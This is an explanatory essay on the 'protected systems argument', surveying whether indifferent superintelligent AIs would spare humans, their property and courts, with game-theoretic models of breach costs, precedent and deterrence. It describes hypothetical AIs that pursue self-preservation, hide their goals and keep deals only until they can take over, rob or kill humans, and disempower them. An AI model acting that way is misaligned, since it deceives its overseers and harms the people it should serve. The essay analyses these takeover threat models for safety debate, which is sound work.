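# Would superintelligent agents leave weaker agents alone? The protected systems argument and its critics

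## What is the protected systems argument?

The protected systems argument holds that very powerful AI agents would leave weaker agents such as humans intact, along with the courts, property rights and other institutions that protect humans, because the powerful agents would lose more than they gained by destroying them. The argument belongs to a wider debate about whether people could live safely alongside machines much more capable than themselves. Many proposals in that debate aim to give the machines good values. The protected systems argument is about how safe people would be if that effort failed and a stronger agent held back only because of what it would lose by attacking them.

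A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill from September 2026 that has not become law, sets a lower bar and includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. An indifferent AI gives human welfare no weight, so it neither seeks to harm people nor avoids harming them. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people die.

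Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to use the same means, such as gaining resources and removing threats. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would still have reason to gather unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats to itself.

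A protected system is a weaker agent, or an institution such as a court or a property regime, that is costly to attack because it or others defend it. The breach cost is everything an attacker must spend or lose to overcome those defences. Alaska is an example. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi puts the state's wealth at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property, and asks why the rest of the United States does not take it. The other states could change the law that forbids this. Assadi answers that people who make expropriation normal have to fear being next, and that even those who escape it will find little to buy, because others will stop working and investing.

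### The premises, and where each can fail

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Weaker agents and the institutions around them have defenders.
2. Overcoming those defenders is costly.
3. What the attacker would win is small for an agent that is already very rich.
4. A rational agent turns down bargains in which it loses.
5. So a rational and very rich agent leaves the weak and their institutions alone.

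Police, courts and armies defend many weak people today, but they could not do so if one agent outgrew all the others. Katja Grace, who defends a version of the argument in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, concedes that an agent more powerful than the rest of the world combined need not worry about the law. Assadi accepts the same limit, because a lone superintelligence would have no peers who might see a robbery as a warning. The defenders might also stay strong but stop protecting humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could coordinate with each other without including people. The piece is an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts human extinction.

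Defences that are hard to breach now may be easy to breach later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself, which makes a deal with humans and probably keeps it only until it is capable of a takeover. While it is still the weaker party, such an AI has reason to hide its goals. Hiding them could make a breach easier, since an attacker that people trust may get past their defences with little resistance.

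The small prize is the premise most easily misread, because a prize can be tiny beside the attacker's wealth and still exceed the resources needed for the breach. The argument's supporters tend to compare the Earth with everything else a superintelligence could have. Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI can harvest both the sun and the biosphere, so what matters is whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a billionaire does not hand a stranger $77 just because the sum is trivial to him. The prize may also include safety. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares expects an AI to find it easier to destroy them than to guard against whatever they build next.

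Two rational parties can end up in a losing bargain together. In a law review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model humans and AIs under present law as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, each side's best strategy is to disempower or destroy the other, no matter what the other does, even though conflict is costly and both would be better off if neither attacked. A commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot credibly promise to keep it later, can have a similar result. And an agent that refuses losing bargains will still attack if it expects to gain. Bostrom warns that the pi-calculating AI would turn on humanity as soon as it expected more decimals from destroying people than from cooperating with them.

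Much also depends on what the agent counts as a cost. Grace writes that, at first glance, an AI would take a person's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the person might produce with it. This local cost-benefit test counts only the gains and costs of a single attack and leaves out the effects on everything else the attacker owns. Grace objects that it imagines one AI dealing with one human and then generalises to a world with many of each, in which third parties may react to the theft.

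"Protected systems" is a label for a family of arguments, whose defenders disagree about who would react to a breach, why, and how the breach would hurt the attacker. In the simplest version, the weak defend themselves and an attacker has to beat them. Grace, taking up the economist Robin Hanson's claim that law is humans' best protection against superintelligent robots, expects protection to come from a large coalition whose members have committed to side with whoever is under attack. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property rights would come to rely on the property system, and so would not undermine it by killing or robbing humans. Salib and Goldstein think the protection does not exist yet, and that the law would have to create it by letting AIs make contracts and hold property.

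These versions have different weaknesses. Better weapons could defeat a population that relies on its own resistance, but they would matter much less against a coalition whose members all have the same weapons. The main risk with a coalition is that its members might stop protecting humans.

### Three reasons to spare the weak

According to the protected systems argument, a strong agent may leave a weak one alone because attacking it isn't worth the trouble. People often confuse this with two other reasons for sparing a weak agent, that it is useful and that the strong agent cares about it. For example, a farmer may leave a hornets' nest in a far hedge because clearing it is more trouble than the ground is worth, keep cows for their milk, and let an old horse live out its days in the paddock out of fondness.

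Soares uses cows and horses to distinguish being useful from being cared about. The horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the horses that remain without an economic use are there because some people like having them around. The cow population may also fall once laboratories can grow meat. Soares expects that humans would likewise stop being useful to a capable enough AI, because it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. An AI that cared about humans would still care after they stopped being useful, but someone would have to make it care first. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole task of aligning it with human values.

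The protected systems argument has to work even if AIs don't care about humans. Some versions rely partly on usefulness. In Assadi's version, the AIs need the property system, and humans are safe because they are part of it, even if their labour has become worthless. This is stronger than a plain appeal to trade, which requires humans to keep offering something the AIs want. But the AIs might keep the system and expel its human members. Assadi lists property rights for AIs alone among the alternatives that the existing system has to beat.

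Some of the optimism in this debate depends on AI caring at least a little about humans, even when the stated argument is that sparing them would take few resources. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who answered Soares in a comment under the same post, thinks sparing humans would take such a small share of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would decide the matter. An AI that didn't care at all would have no reason to give up even a very small gain, unless some defender made that gain hard to collect.

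The critics' replies divide the same way. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares treat two points as relatively central to their answers: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. If correct, these points rule out usefulness and care as reasons for an AI to leave humans alone. Neither point addresses a weak agent whose defenders can impose heavy losses on an attacker. That case needs a separate answer, such as the claim that AIs would form a legal order of their own.

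### Seizure and side effects

A strong agent can destroy a weak one without attacking it. The usual example is an ant hill, which the physicist Stephen Hawking used in a Reddit Q&A republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants, Hawking observed, but the project will still destroy any ant hill in the area it floods. Others find the comparison reassuring, because people could kill far more ants than they do, seldom go out of their way to kill them, and share most of the planet with them.

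Both observations about ants are correct, and they concern different dangers. The abundance of ants suggests that a strong agent often has no reason to target a weak one. In Hawking's dam example, the strong agent harms the weak one without needing a reason to.

Protections are better at deterring an AI from seizing a system than from harming it as a side effect. An AI that tries to seize a power station or a bank's deposits has to spend resources getting past locks, guards and courts before it gains anything. It doesn't have to breach these protections to cause harm as a side effect. Similarly, a wall around an ant hill doesn't make it harder to build a dam that floods the whole valley, so it gives the builder no reason to choose another site.

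The corresponding danger for humans is industry on an enormous scale. Soares gives the example of a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the sun that would capture its output and leave the Earth to freeze. Christiano thinks a more important and more plausible danger is that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

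Some defences do work against this kind of harm. Human law can make a factory pay for a river it has poisoned, and a court with real power over AIs could in principle hold them liable in the same way. But the court would need to notice the damage, trace it and collect from the party responsible, which is more than a guard needs to do to stop a thief. The possibility of such a court is one reason the version of the argument that relies on law covers more cases than the version that relies on resistance.

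Communication also helps protect weaker agents. Grace (2023) argues that people do not trade with ants because they cannot talk to them, and that ants could otherwise do plenty of useful work. With even a crude message, people could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden if they left, instead of killing them. AIs and humans can talk, so an AI could at least ask people to move out of the way. This would help if the AI were going to flood a valley, but much less if it were going to change the atmosphere or sunlight of the whole planet.

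In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons people might die from a takeover. Killing them might help the AIs win or keep power, industrial expansion might destroy their surroundings, or the AIs might actively want them dead. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive to keep humans alive could prevent many of the deaths from expansion, but would probably do little about the others. Breach costs follow nearly the opposite pattern, because they matter to an AI deciding whether to fight, but most of the defences that impose them are gone once it has won and is building.

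### Survival and a share of power

Even if the argument is right and AIs leave every protected system alone, humans could still lose nearly all influence over the future. They would keep their lives, property and courts, but most of what a superintelligence might want lies outside any existing defence. Nobody guards the asteroids or the other stars, so AIs could take them without breaking into anything. Human owners might stay as rich as they are now while an AI economy grew around them, until their share of total wealth was negligible.

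In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov thinks this sort of outcome is likely if AI development continues on its present course. In this scenario, humanity survives and may live very well on modest resources, but never gets more than a tiny fraction of the universe's resources. Unlike the protected systems argument, his forecast depends on AIs caring at least slightly about human welfare. Greenblatt also thinks a takeover would leave humans disempowered even if they survived, and would probably make the long-run future much less good.

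Disempowerment may come by force. Sanders and Casar have this in mind when they extend their ban to any system that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. The protected systems argument applies directly to such an attempt, because a government is a protected system. The argument is much less help to people whose institutions survive while the important decisions come to be made elsewhere.

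How much this limits the argument's value depends on what one hopes to save. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the cosmos, so warnings of near-certain death should be accurate. Soares replied that he focuses on making the future of the physical universe wonderful, and he doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. By Soares's standard, humans who were safe inside their fences would still have lost most of what was at stake.

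## Why would agents strong enough to break the law keep it?

Agents that could easily break a law may still want to keep it, because the same law protects them from each other. This is the institutional version of the protected systems argument. Its supporters, who mostly write on blogs and forums, think even an indifferent AI has a reason to respect human property, since robbing humans would weaken the rules that protect its own property.

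### Humans in retirement

Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would want a place where employers needed their skills, goods were cheap, and people seldom robbed or killed each other. Hardly anyone would look for a country of weak and stupid people, or choose one by its inhabitants' answers to surveys about their values. Someone retiring there would care less about employers, but just as much about robbery.

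Hanson expects humans to be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than people. Human labour would be worth little, but humans would still own property. In a very rich economy, even a modest income from that property could pay for a comfortable life. This would require the robots to obey a law that protects human property. Hanson hopes they will keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use in dealing with humans. The robots' ultimate goals would then matter much less, as long as they pursued them through trade.

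The philosopher David Chalmers wrote that if a superintelligent system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people already live at peace with distant foreigners whose values they do not share. He thinks this peace depends on the ability to make commitments and monitor important acts, and very little on empathy. He accepts that rich robots could outbid humans for scarce goods, but he thinks modest savings could support many human descendants if property rights stay secure.

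Writers disagree about whether they would stay secure. In *on owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen objects that property always rests on somebody's power to defend it. The Aztecs had gold but were weaker in war, and the Spanish took it. Assadi, on AXRP, answers that conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. But by his own account, the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made the country easier to run. That is a reason to spare useful people, which Hanson's retirees may not be.

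The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also compares humans to pensioners. He estimates that an American on a six-figure salary gives about a fifth of it to old people in taxes. Few would give that much out of kindness, but they pay because emigrating or living as an outlaw would be worse. At a tax rate of 99%, many would leave. Patel therefore wants to give AIs a stake in existing law and keep their obligations under it moderate. He thinks humans will have a strong bargaining position at first, because they own the computers, factories and power contracts that AIs need. AIs that left to build their own civilisation in the desert would fall behind those that leased human factories.

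This leverage lasts only until AIs have their own factories. History offers some hope that institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that writers on the far future underrate markets and democracy, much as Marx did when he predicted that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. Instead, wages rose and voters built welfare states. They add that these institutions will have to change, perhaps radically, to include AIs, since AI voters who could easily copy themselves might make elections unworkable. The comparison with Marx's time is only partly reassuring, because nineteenth-century employers needed their workers, who could threaten to strike. Humans living off their property could not make that threat, so their safety would depend on whatever reasons AIs had for wanting law among themselves.

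### Does law depend on human nature?

Katja Grace asks whether the forces that keep law stable today would work on any group of agents or only on humans. If they depend on human psychology, law might fail once AIs hold most of the power. She finds two forces that seem to work on any group.

One reason is that plotting is difficult. Anyone who abandons the coalition that enforces the law can expect punishment, unless agents with most of the power abandon it at the same moment. To arrange that, a plotter has to approach many others, any of whom might report the plot. Those who don't report it risk punishment too. The more recruits the plotter finds, the more likely someone is to notice.

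A successful robbery also makes the next one easier to organise. The winners now belong to a smaller group, and everyone in it has just seen a majority rob a minority and get away with it, so each of them will find it easier to believe that others would join in again. Agents who cannot be sure of staying on the winning side therefore have a reason not to begin. Some agents may be certain of their position, but Grace thinks this only makes it harder to find a majority among the rest.

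Grace also considers compassion and conformity, two forces that may be peculiar to humans. To see how much compassion matters, she looks at groups who receive little of it, such as criminals and hated minorities, and thinks they still fare much better than they would without law. She admits she has not studied this closely. She also counts a statute that lets a majority rob a minority as a breach of law, so she classes some of the worst treatment of minorities as a failure of law.

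Guive Assadi offers evidence that respect for property is not an instinct. According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, hunter-gatherer bands expect a good hunter to hand over his kill to the group. They ridicule and shun hunters who refuse, and sometimes murder them. Secure private property came later, with large and complex societies. Matthew Barnett, another defender of the institutional argument, thinks people adopted property and contract because they worked, and that AIs facing similar problems would adopt them for the same reason.

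One of Barnett's critics replied that people may have no instinct for property but still have a strong instinct for following their group's norms. Most people never seriously consider theft, because they want to look good to those they respect. In a population made up almost entirely of sociopaths, nobody could assume that the police, the judges or the soldiers guarding the weapons were honest. The hunter-gatherer example does not settle this, since the members of a band that punishes a selfish hunter also care about its norms. Grace's first mechanism is therefore less general than it looks, because it requires agents who will punish a breach, and indifferent AIs would do so only if it benefited them.

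### The fear of being next

Barnett begins by arguing that an AI that works much better than humans can become far richer than them by selling its labour. A takeover would add little to that wealth and might fail. As humans grow weaker, they become easier to defeat, but the AI also has less reason to attack them. Barnett points out that Jeff Bezos has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his power.

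Barnett's opponents reply that a misaligned AI might obey the law only until nobody could punish it. He answers that AIs would also want protection against other AIs. A society that seized the wealth of everyone over 80 would alarm people in their seventies, and he thinks obsolete AIs would be in much the same position as the old. Like Grace, he makes an exception for an agent more powerful than everyone else combined.

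Assadi also expects a robbery to hurt AIs that aren't robbed, by discouraging work and investment. On AXRP he cites Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. The country was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation did not cause the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from nearly every owner at once. The example therefore suggests that a general breakdown of property is very damaging, but it is little evidence about whether robbing one group of owners would cause such a breakdown.

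The removal of the Cherokees from Georgia is closer to the case in question. Assadi describes how Andrew Jackson's government broke its agreements with them and took their land. Tribes further west then had good reason to distrust American offers, and he argues that this made the Indian Wars more costly. The robbery of one group did change how others behaved, but those others were possible victims themselves, and the government took the land anyway. Assadi calls the policy irrational and blames it partly on racism, but the case still shows that a government can go ahead with a robbery that makes its later wars more costly.

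The pseudonymous blogger Roko describes secure property rights as an equilibrium, an arrangement that no player gains by abandoning alone. He says it arises among many players when power shifts unpredictably and the players either dislike risk or gain from the investment, trade and specialisation that security allows, or both.

Unpredictable power is not enough to make agents prefer secure property. Suppose two AIs own 100 units each, and a coin toss decides which of them takes everything. Each still expects 100 units on average, so a risk-neutral AI has no reason to prefer secure property. An AI would prefer security if it disliked risk, or if the danger of robbery reduced production. If only 160 units were left to fight over, for example, each AI would expect 80 on average.

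When a critic asked how cautious and how specialised AIs would have to be, Roko replied that large, technologically advanced societies have historically had strong property rights. That evidence comes from humans, who are both cautious and specialised, so it doesn't show how much of either trait AIs would need.

### Pricing the precedent

All these writers rely on the same mechanism, and a small model makes it easier to examine. Suppose that N equally powerful AIs could rob humans of property worth V and divide it evenly. Each would gain V/N. By taking part, each would also raise by q the probability that other agents later rob it of an amount L. The precedent cost, meaning the expected loss to an agent from making it more normal to rob agents like itself, is q times L. An AI refrains when

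qL > V/N

The model leaves out the breach cost, which would be a further reason to refrain.

Suppose a thousand AIs own $1 trillion each, and all humans together own another $1 trillion. If the AIs robbed the humans and split the proceeds equally, each would gain $1 billion. If each AI might later lose everything it owned before the robbery, L is $1 trillion, and the robbery isn't worth the risk once q exceeds one in a thousand. If humans owned only $1 billion in total, each AI would gain $1 million, and the robbery wouldn't be worth the risk once q exceeded one in a million. The local cost-benefit test includes the $1 billion gain but leaves out the risk of losing $1 trillion.

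The number of AIs has no effect on these thresholds. If ten AIs held the same total wealth, each would have a hundred times as much to gain from the robbery and a hundred times as much to lose. As long as each AI stands to lose its whole fortune, the critical value of q is human wealth divided by AI wealth. Adding more AIs can make humans safer only if it raises q.

A low threshold is good news only if q is above it, and none of these writers estimates q, which measures how much robbing humans would change an AI's own danger. That change may be very different from how much danger the AI is in. An AI that expects a stronger rival to rob it whatever happens to humans has a q of zero, however great the danger. And q might shrink as humans own less, because robbing a group that owns almost nothing may alarm nobody.

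There is also a free-rider problem. If 999 of the thousand AIs are going to rob humans, the precedent will exist whatever the last AI does, so by staying out it gives up its $1 billion and gains almost no safety. The danger of setting a precedent gives AIs a reason to want a rule against robbery, but each has much less reason to obey it when others are breaking it, unless the AIs that want the rule also punish those that break it.

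Assadi's point about lost production adds a second cost, D, which an AI bears even if nobody ever robs it. The AI then refrains when qL + D is greater than V/N. If each AI in the example bought $100 billion of work a year from other AIs, and the robbery frightened those AIs into charging 1% more, the extra wages would cancel each AI's $1 billion gain within a year.

Agents would fear the precedent itself only if there were many of them, they were unsure of their future rank, and no clear line separated those who get robbed from those who are safe. Lermen thinks there would be a clear line, because AIs could recognise each other's property without recognising ours. Even if there were no such line, the argument would fail if there were only a few agents or if they were sure of their future rank.

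### Are there enough independent agents?

The mechanism would not work if one AI overtook everyone else. In his essay, last edited in January 2026, Assadi gives a 5–10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. He thinks it unlikely because the process would have to run on a fixed stock of chips and produce its own data. On AXRP he put the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or slavery at around 5–10% if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. The possibility of a single AI racing ahead was a large part of his reason. These figures are personal judgements. His case for giving AIs rights also differs from that of Salib and Goldstein, who rely more on trade with humans.

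Even a world with billions of AIs may contain few independent agents. Roko expects competing firms to keep each other in check. A cat food company that tried to conquer the world to make more cat food would lose ground to rivals working on new flavours, and the police would step in. A critic replied that many AIs could be copies of a few models with the same goals. Two copies of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips have no reason to care which of them owns the factory. N in the model should therefore count separate interests, and a million copies of three AI models might count as only three agents. Grace observes that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover more easily than millions could.

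Power may also be very unequal. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Assadi about a case where the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker ones do the other 40%, and humans do none. The best AIs in this case have no fear of being robbed next. Assadi replied that if they robbed humans, the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan suggested that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first. He added that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple work, so the best AIs would have to build replacements for the ones they had killed. Both thought it was an open question how well AIs could protect their hardware from sabotage.

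With more agents, there are also more possible robbers. Filan worried that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that the first seizure would make others more likely. If a thousand AIs each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would do so is above 99%. Assadi found this possible chain reaction somewhat concerning, but answered that AIs might police each other to protect the system. A larger number of AIs is reassuring only if most of them would act against the first robber.

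### Will the strong stay strong?

Goldstein and Salib point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They use the example to argue that whoever first claims resources in space will not necessarily keep control of them. The example also suggests that an AI at the top of the economy should not count on staying there.

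Assadi expects AIs to worry more specifically that better AIs will make them obsolete. He imagines three grades of AI above humans, with A the weakest and C the strongest. If the AIs rob humans for no longer being useful, the A AIs can see that they will one day be in the same position, still owning property but with no work to offer. Filan objected that AIs could protect every agent that does useful work and rob the rest. Assadi answered that nobody who may stop being useful would want that rule.

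AIs might avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thinks upgrading AIs would be easier because engineers can design them for it from the start, whereas human brains did not evolve to be upgraded. If he is right, the leading AIs could keep their lead for a very long time while humans fell further behind.

Progress might also end. Suppose everyone knows that some generation of AIs will be the last and best. It will have no successor to fear, so precedent gives it no reason to spare anyone. The generation before it can then expect the same treatment whether or not it robbed humans, so it loses that reason for restraint too. The same logic applies to each earlier generation. Uncertainty about when progress will stop weakens this argument. Assadi also argues that an AI could be displaced even after science was finished, because tastes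 and ways of organising companies would keep changing.

A harder problem is that stronger successors might ignore how their predecessors treated humans. Grace's mechanism works because a robber needs allies, and a past robbery makes allies easier to find. A successor strong enough to act alone would not need allies. It would weigh what it could gain by robbing humans against what it could lose, and how earlier generations behaved would hardly affect its decision.

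Human behaviour towards animals suggests that the fear of being next can also be weak in practice. Filan pointed out that people who expect AIs to surpass them could stop killing pigs to set a better example. Few do, and he thinks that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian. Assadi replied that pigs do not observe any rule against killing, and that until recently most people had never thought about being outranked by AIs. He expects AIs, by contrast, to be well aware that better AIs are coming.

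## When does attacking a defended system pay?

An AI with no reason to fear setting a precedent would still have to pay for an attack, and the attack might fail. V is the value of the prize to the attacker, C is the breach cost, and p is the chance that the attack succeeds. L stood for losses to later robbers in the model of precedent. Here it stands for what the attacker loses if the defender or its allies retaliate, and r is the chance that they do. If the attacker cares only about its average gain, attacking pays when

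pV > C + rL

An attacker that also worried about precedent would add that cost to the right-hand side.

Suppose a prize is worth 100, and an attack uses resources worth 30 and succeeds half the time. The attacker gains 20 on average. If there is also a 40% chance of retaliation that would do damage worth 60, the expected damage is 24, and the attacker loses 4 on average.

Retaliation deters a strong attacker much better if it follows successful attacks as well as failed ones. Suppose an attack on the same prize has a 90% chance of success and the attacker would lose 200 to any retaliation. If only a failed attack brings retaliation, the attacker expects to lose 20 to it and still has an expected net gain of 40. If retaliation is certain, the attacker has an expected net loss of 140. A victim that has lost everything can seldom retaliate, so the threat of retaliation after a successful attack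 usually has to come from someone else.

### From effort to a chance of winning

The inequality takes p and C as given, but an attacker can usually improve its chances by spending more. Economists describe this with contest success functions, formulas that turn the efforts of two opponents into each side's chance of winning. The most common one is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where x is the attacker's effort, y is the defender's, and m is the decisiveness of effort, meaning how strongly an advantage in effort affects the result. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, combines this formula with a payoff of Vp − C, which is the attack inequality without retaliation.

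The table gives the attacker's chance of winning for the same efforts at different levels of decisiveness.

| Attacker's effort per unit of the defender's | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |

When decisiveness (m) is low, even an attacker with vast resources has difficulty making victory nearly certain. A 99% chance of winning takes 9,801 times the defender's effort at m = 0.5, 99 times at m = 1, and less than five times at m = 3. Nobody knows which value would apply to a conflict between humans and AIs. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of these functions even for human conflicts.

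Without measurements, theorists choose a formula for its properties. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) works out which assumptions lead to which formulas. The key assumption is that the outcome of a fight between two parties depends only on their own weapons. This fits poorly with the protected systems argument, which often relies on third parties. Their help has to be counted as part of y if they fight beside the defender, or as part of rL if they punish the attacker afterwards.

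The formula above depends on the ratio of the two efforts, so 2,000 against 1,000 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. Another version depends on the difference between them. The choice matters most for a side too weak to fight, because under the ratio formula a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any. Two unarmed sides can stay unarmed under the difference formula but never under the ratio formula, where the smallest effort would raise either side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

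Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields and full information, while the difference formula suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor that gets tired or distracted. In one of his examples of the difference formula, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, and the second spends nothing and gives up but still keeps about 7% of the prize. He points out that a victor has to use resources to find and extract the spoils even when nobody resists. A superintelligence would probably be better informed than a human army and less prone to fatigue, so humans who surrendered to one might keep less.

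Defenders often get more out of each unit of effort, for instance because they hold favourable ground. To model this, Garfinkel and Skaperdas multiply one side's term in the formula by φ and the other's by 1 − φ. If the attacker's multiplier is 0.2 and the defender's is 0.8, the attacker needs four times the defender's effort for an even chance at m = 1, sixteen times at m = 0.5, and only about 1.6 times at m = 3. A defensive advantage therefore matters much less when effort is very decisive.

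An attack can also take the form of a lawsuit or lobbying. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, apply similar formulas to these contests, in which two sides spend money to persuade a judge or an official. Their formulas account for the court's ability to recognise the better claim and for the judge's bias. Suppose a court's skill gives a rightful owner a nine-to-one advantage. At m = 1, a false claimant would have to produce nine times as much evidence as the owner for an even chance. But if the judge also begins with a nine-to-one bias against the owner, the two effects cancel out, and the claimant needs only as much evidence as the owner. An AI that took property this way might face no retaliation, because the taking would be legal.

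### The limits of self-defence

A system that uses its own resources for defence has reason to stop adding defences before it is completely safe. Each extra unit of defence usually prevents less loss than the one before, so the defender stops when the next unit would use more resources than it would save.

The Gordon–Loeb model applies this reasoning to computer security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates it with an imaginary manufacturer. A breach of one of the company's databases would cost it $100 million, and the chance of a breach is 60%, so the expected loss is $60 million. Spending $4 million reduces the chance to 2.4%. Spending a fifth million would reduce the expected loss by only about $730,000, so the company accepts the remaining risk.

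Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of relationship between spending and risk, a defender's best budget is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. Other researchers have since found cases where this rule fails. Even then, the best budget never exceeds the whole expected loss, because a defender that spent more would be worse off than if it had done nothing.

In this model the threat is fixed, but an intelligent attacker reacts to the defences it sees. Suppose the ratio formula applies with m = 1, the target is worth 100 to both sides, and the defender moves first. If the defender spends y, the attacker's best reply is to spend √(100y) − y, which falls to zero once y reaches 100. The defender therefore does best by spending 25. The attacker then also spends 25 and wins half the time, so the defender loses 75 on average, including the 25 it spends on defence. It could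 prevent the attack by spending 100, the target's full value.

An outside protector can make complete deterrence worthwhile. Suppose an ally would also lose 100 if the target fell. Together, the defender and its ally have 200 at stake, and defences of 25 would leave them with an expected loss of 125. Spending 100 would keep the attacker away and cost them less. In this example, complete deterrence is worthwhile once the defenders' combined stake is at least twice the attacker's prize.

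The ally could also threaten to retaliate. The attacker expects a profit of only 25 against defences of 25, so it will hold back if it expects to lose more than that to retaliation. If the attacker believes the threat, the ally never has to carry it out, so threatening takes far fewer resources than building 75 more units of defence.

Allies may have more at stake than the victim because a breach can harm many others. A company that loses its customers' data, for example, may suffer only a small part of the damage. An extension of the Gordon–Loeb model counts everyone's losses. If a breach is certain without further spending, and would cost the company 10 and other people 90, the ceiling on security spending (37% of the expected loss) is 3.7 when only the company's losses count and 37 when everyone's do. The company has no reason of its own to pay the difference, so the others have to contribute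 or make it spend more, though each would prefer somebody else to pay.

Societies spend heavily on protecting other people's property. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that enforcing property rights is expensive even where property is fairly secure, and that modern states reduce conflict partly by dividing power and governing through law. Police who catch a burglar protect the whole street as well as the house he entered, so it can make sense to spend more on the case than he stole. Whether AIs would do the same for humans depends on how much they would lose by failing to protect them. Some of that loss might come from the precedent it would set.

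Secure property is therefore possible even when nobody is kind, but it usually requires spending on defence. In *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995), Grossman and Kim distinguish offensive weapons from fortifications and examine whether an equilibrium can exist in which nobody makes weapons and property is fully secure. In *Predation and Accumulation* (1995), they model a family that preys on another over many generations. While the predators are much poorer than their prey, the prey tolerate the losses because deterrence would cost more. The predators grow relatively richer and the prey's property becomes less secure, until a later generation of the prey decides to fortify. Humans might likewise tolerate small thefts by early AIs. Waiting would be riskier for humans than for the prey in the model if AIs meanwhile became strong enough to defeat any defence humans could afford.

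Humans value their lives far more than an indifferent AI would value the materials in their bodies. In the example above, a defender that valued the target at 200 would be willing to deter the attack alone. But it would need 100 to spend, and people defending their own survival are limited by how much they own, not by how much they are willing to spend.

### Why the poorer side fights harder

Poorer contenders often do better in a conflict than their resources would suggest. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, named this pattern and explained it by the poorer side's stronger incentive to fight. In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts determine how they share it (Heley, 2022, *The Paradox of Power*). A poor side gives up little by producing less, and most of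 what it can win comes from its rival, so it devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting.

Suppose one side has 140 units of resources, the other has 60, and m is 1. In equilibrium, each puts 50 into fighting, which is 36% of the richer side's resources and 83% of the poorer side's. They produce 100 with what remains, and each can expect half. The poorer side therefore goes from 30% of the resources to 50% of the income. Both sides still end up with less than they could have produced in peace, the poorer side by 10 units and the richer side by 90.

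Garfinkel and Skaperdas state that this result requires both sides to be equally productive, their outputs to simply add together, and the poorer side to own more than m/(m + 2) of what the richer side owns. That threshold is a fifth at m = 0.5, a third at m = 1 and 60% at m = 3. Below it, the poorer side cannot match its rival even by putting everything into fighting. In *Predation and production*, Grossman and Kim (1996) cite an example from Hirshleifer in which a sufficiently poor side puts everything into fighting. Hirshleifer found that the richer side does gain ground when decisiveness is high enough.

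A related result is encouraging for humans facing very productive AIs only if the AIs' advantage doesn't extend to weapons. The more productive side has more to lose by taking resources out of production, so it spends less on fighting. At m = 1, a side that is four times as productive as its rival spends half as much on weapons and wins only a third of the time. An AI that was also four times as good at making weapons would have no special reason to prefer production. It would be in the same position as a side with four times the resources, and the poorer side would keep up with it only within the limits above.

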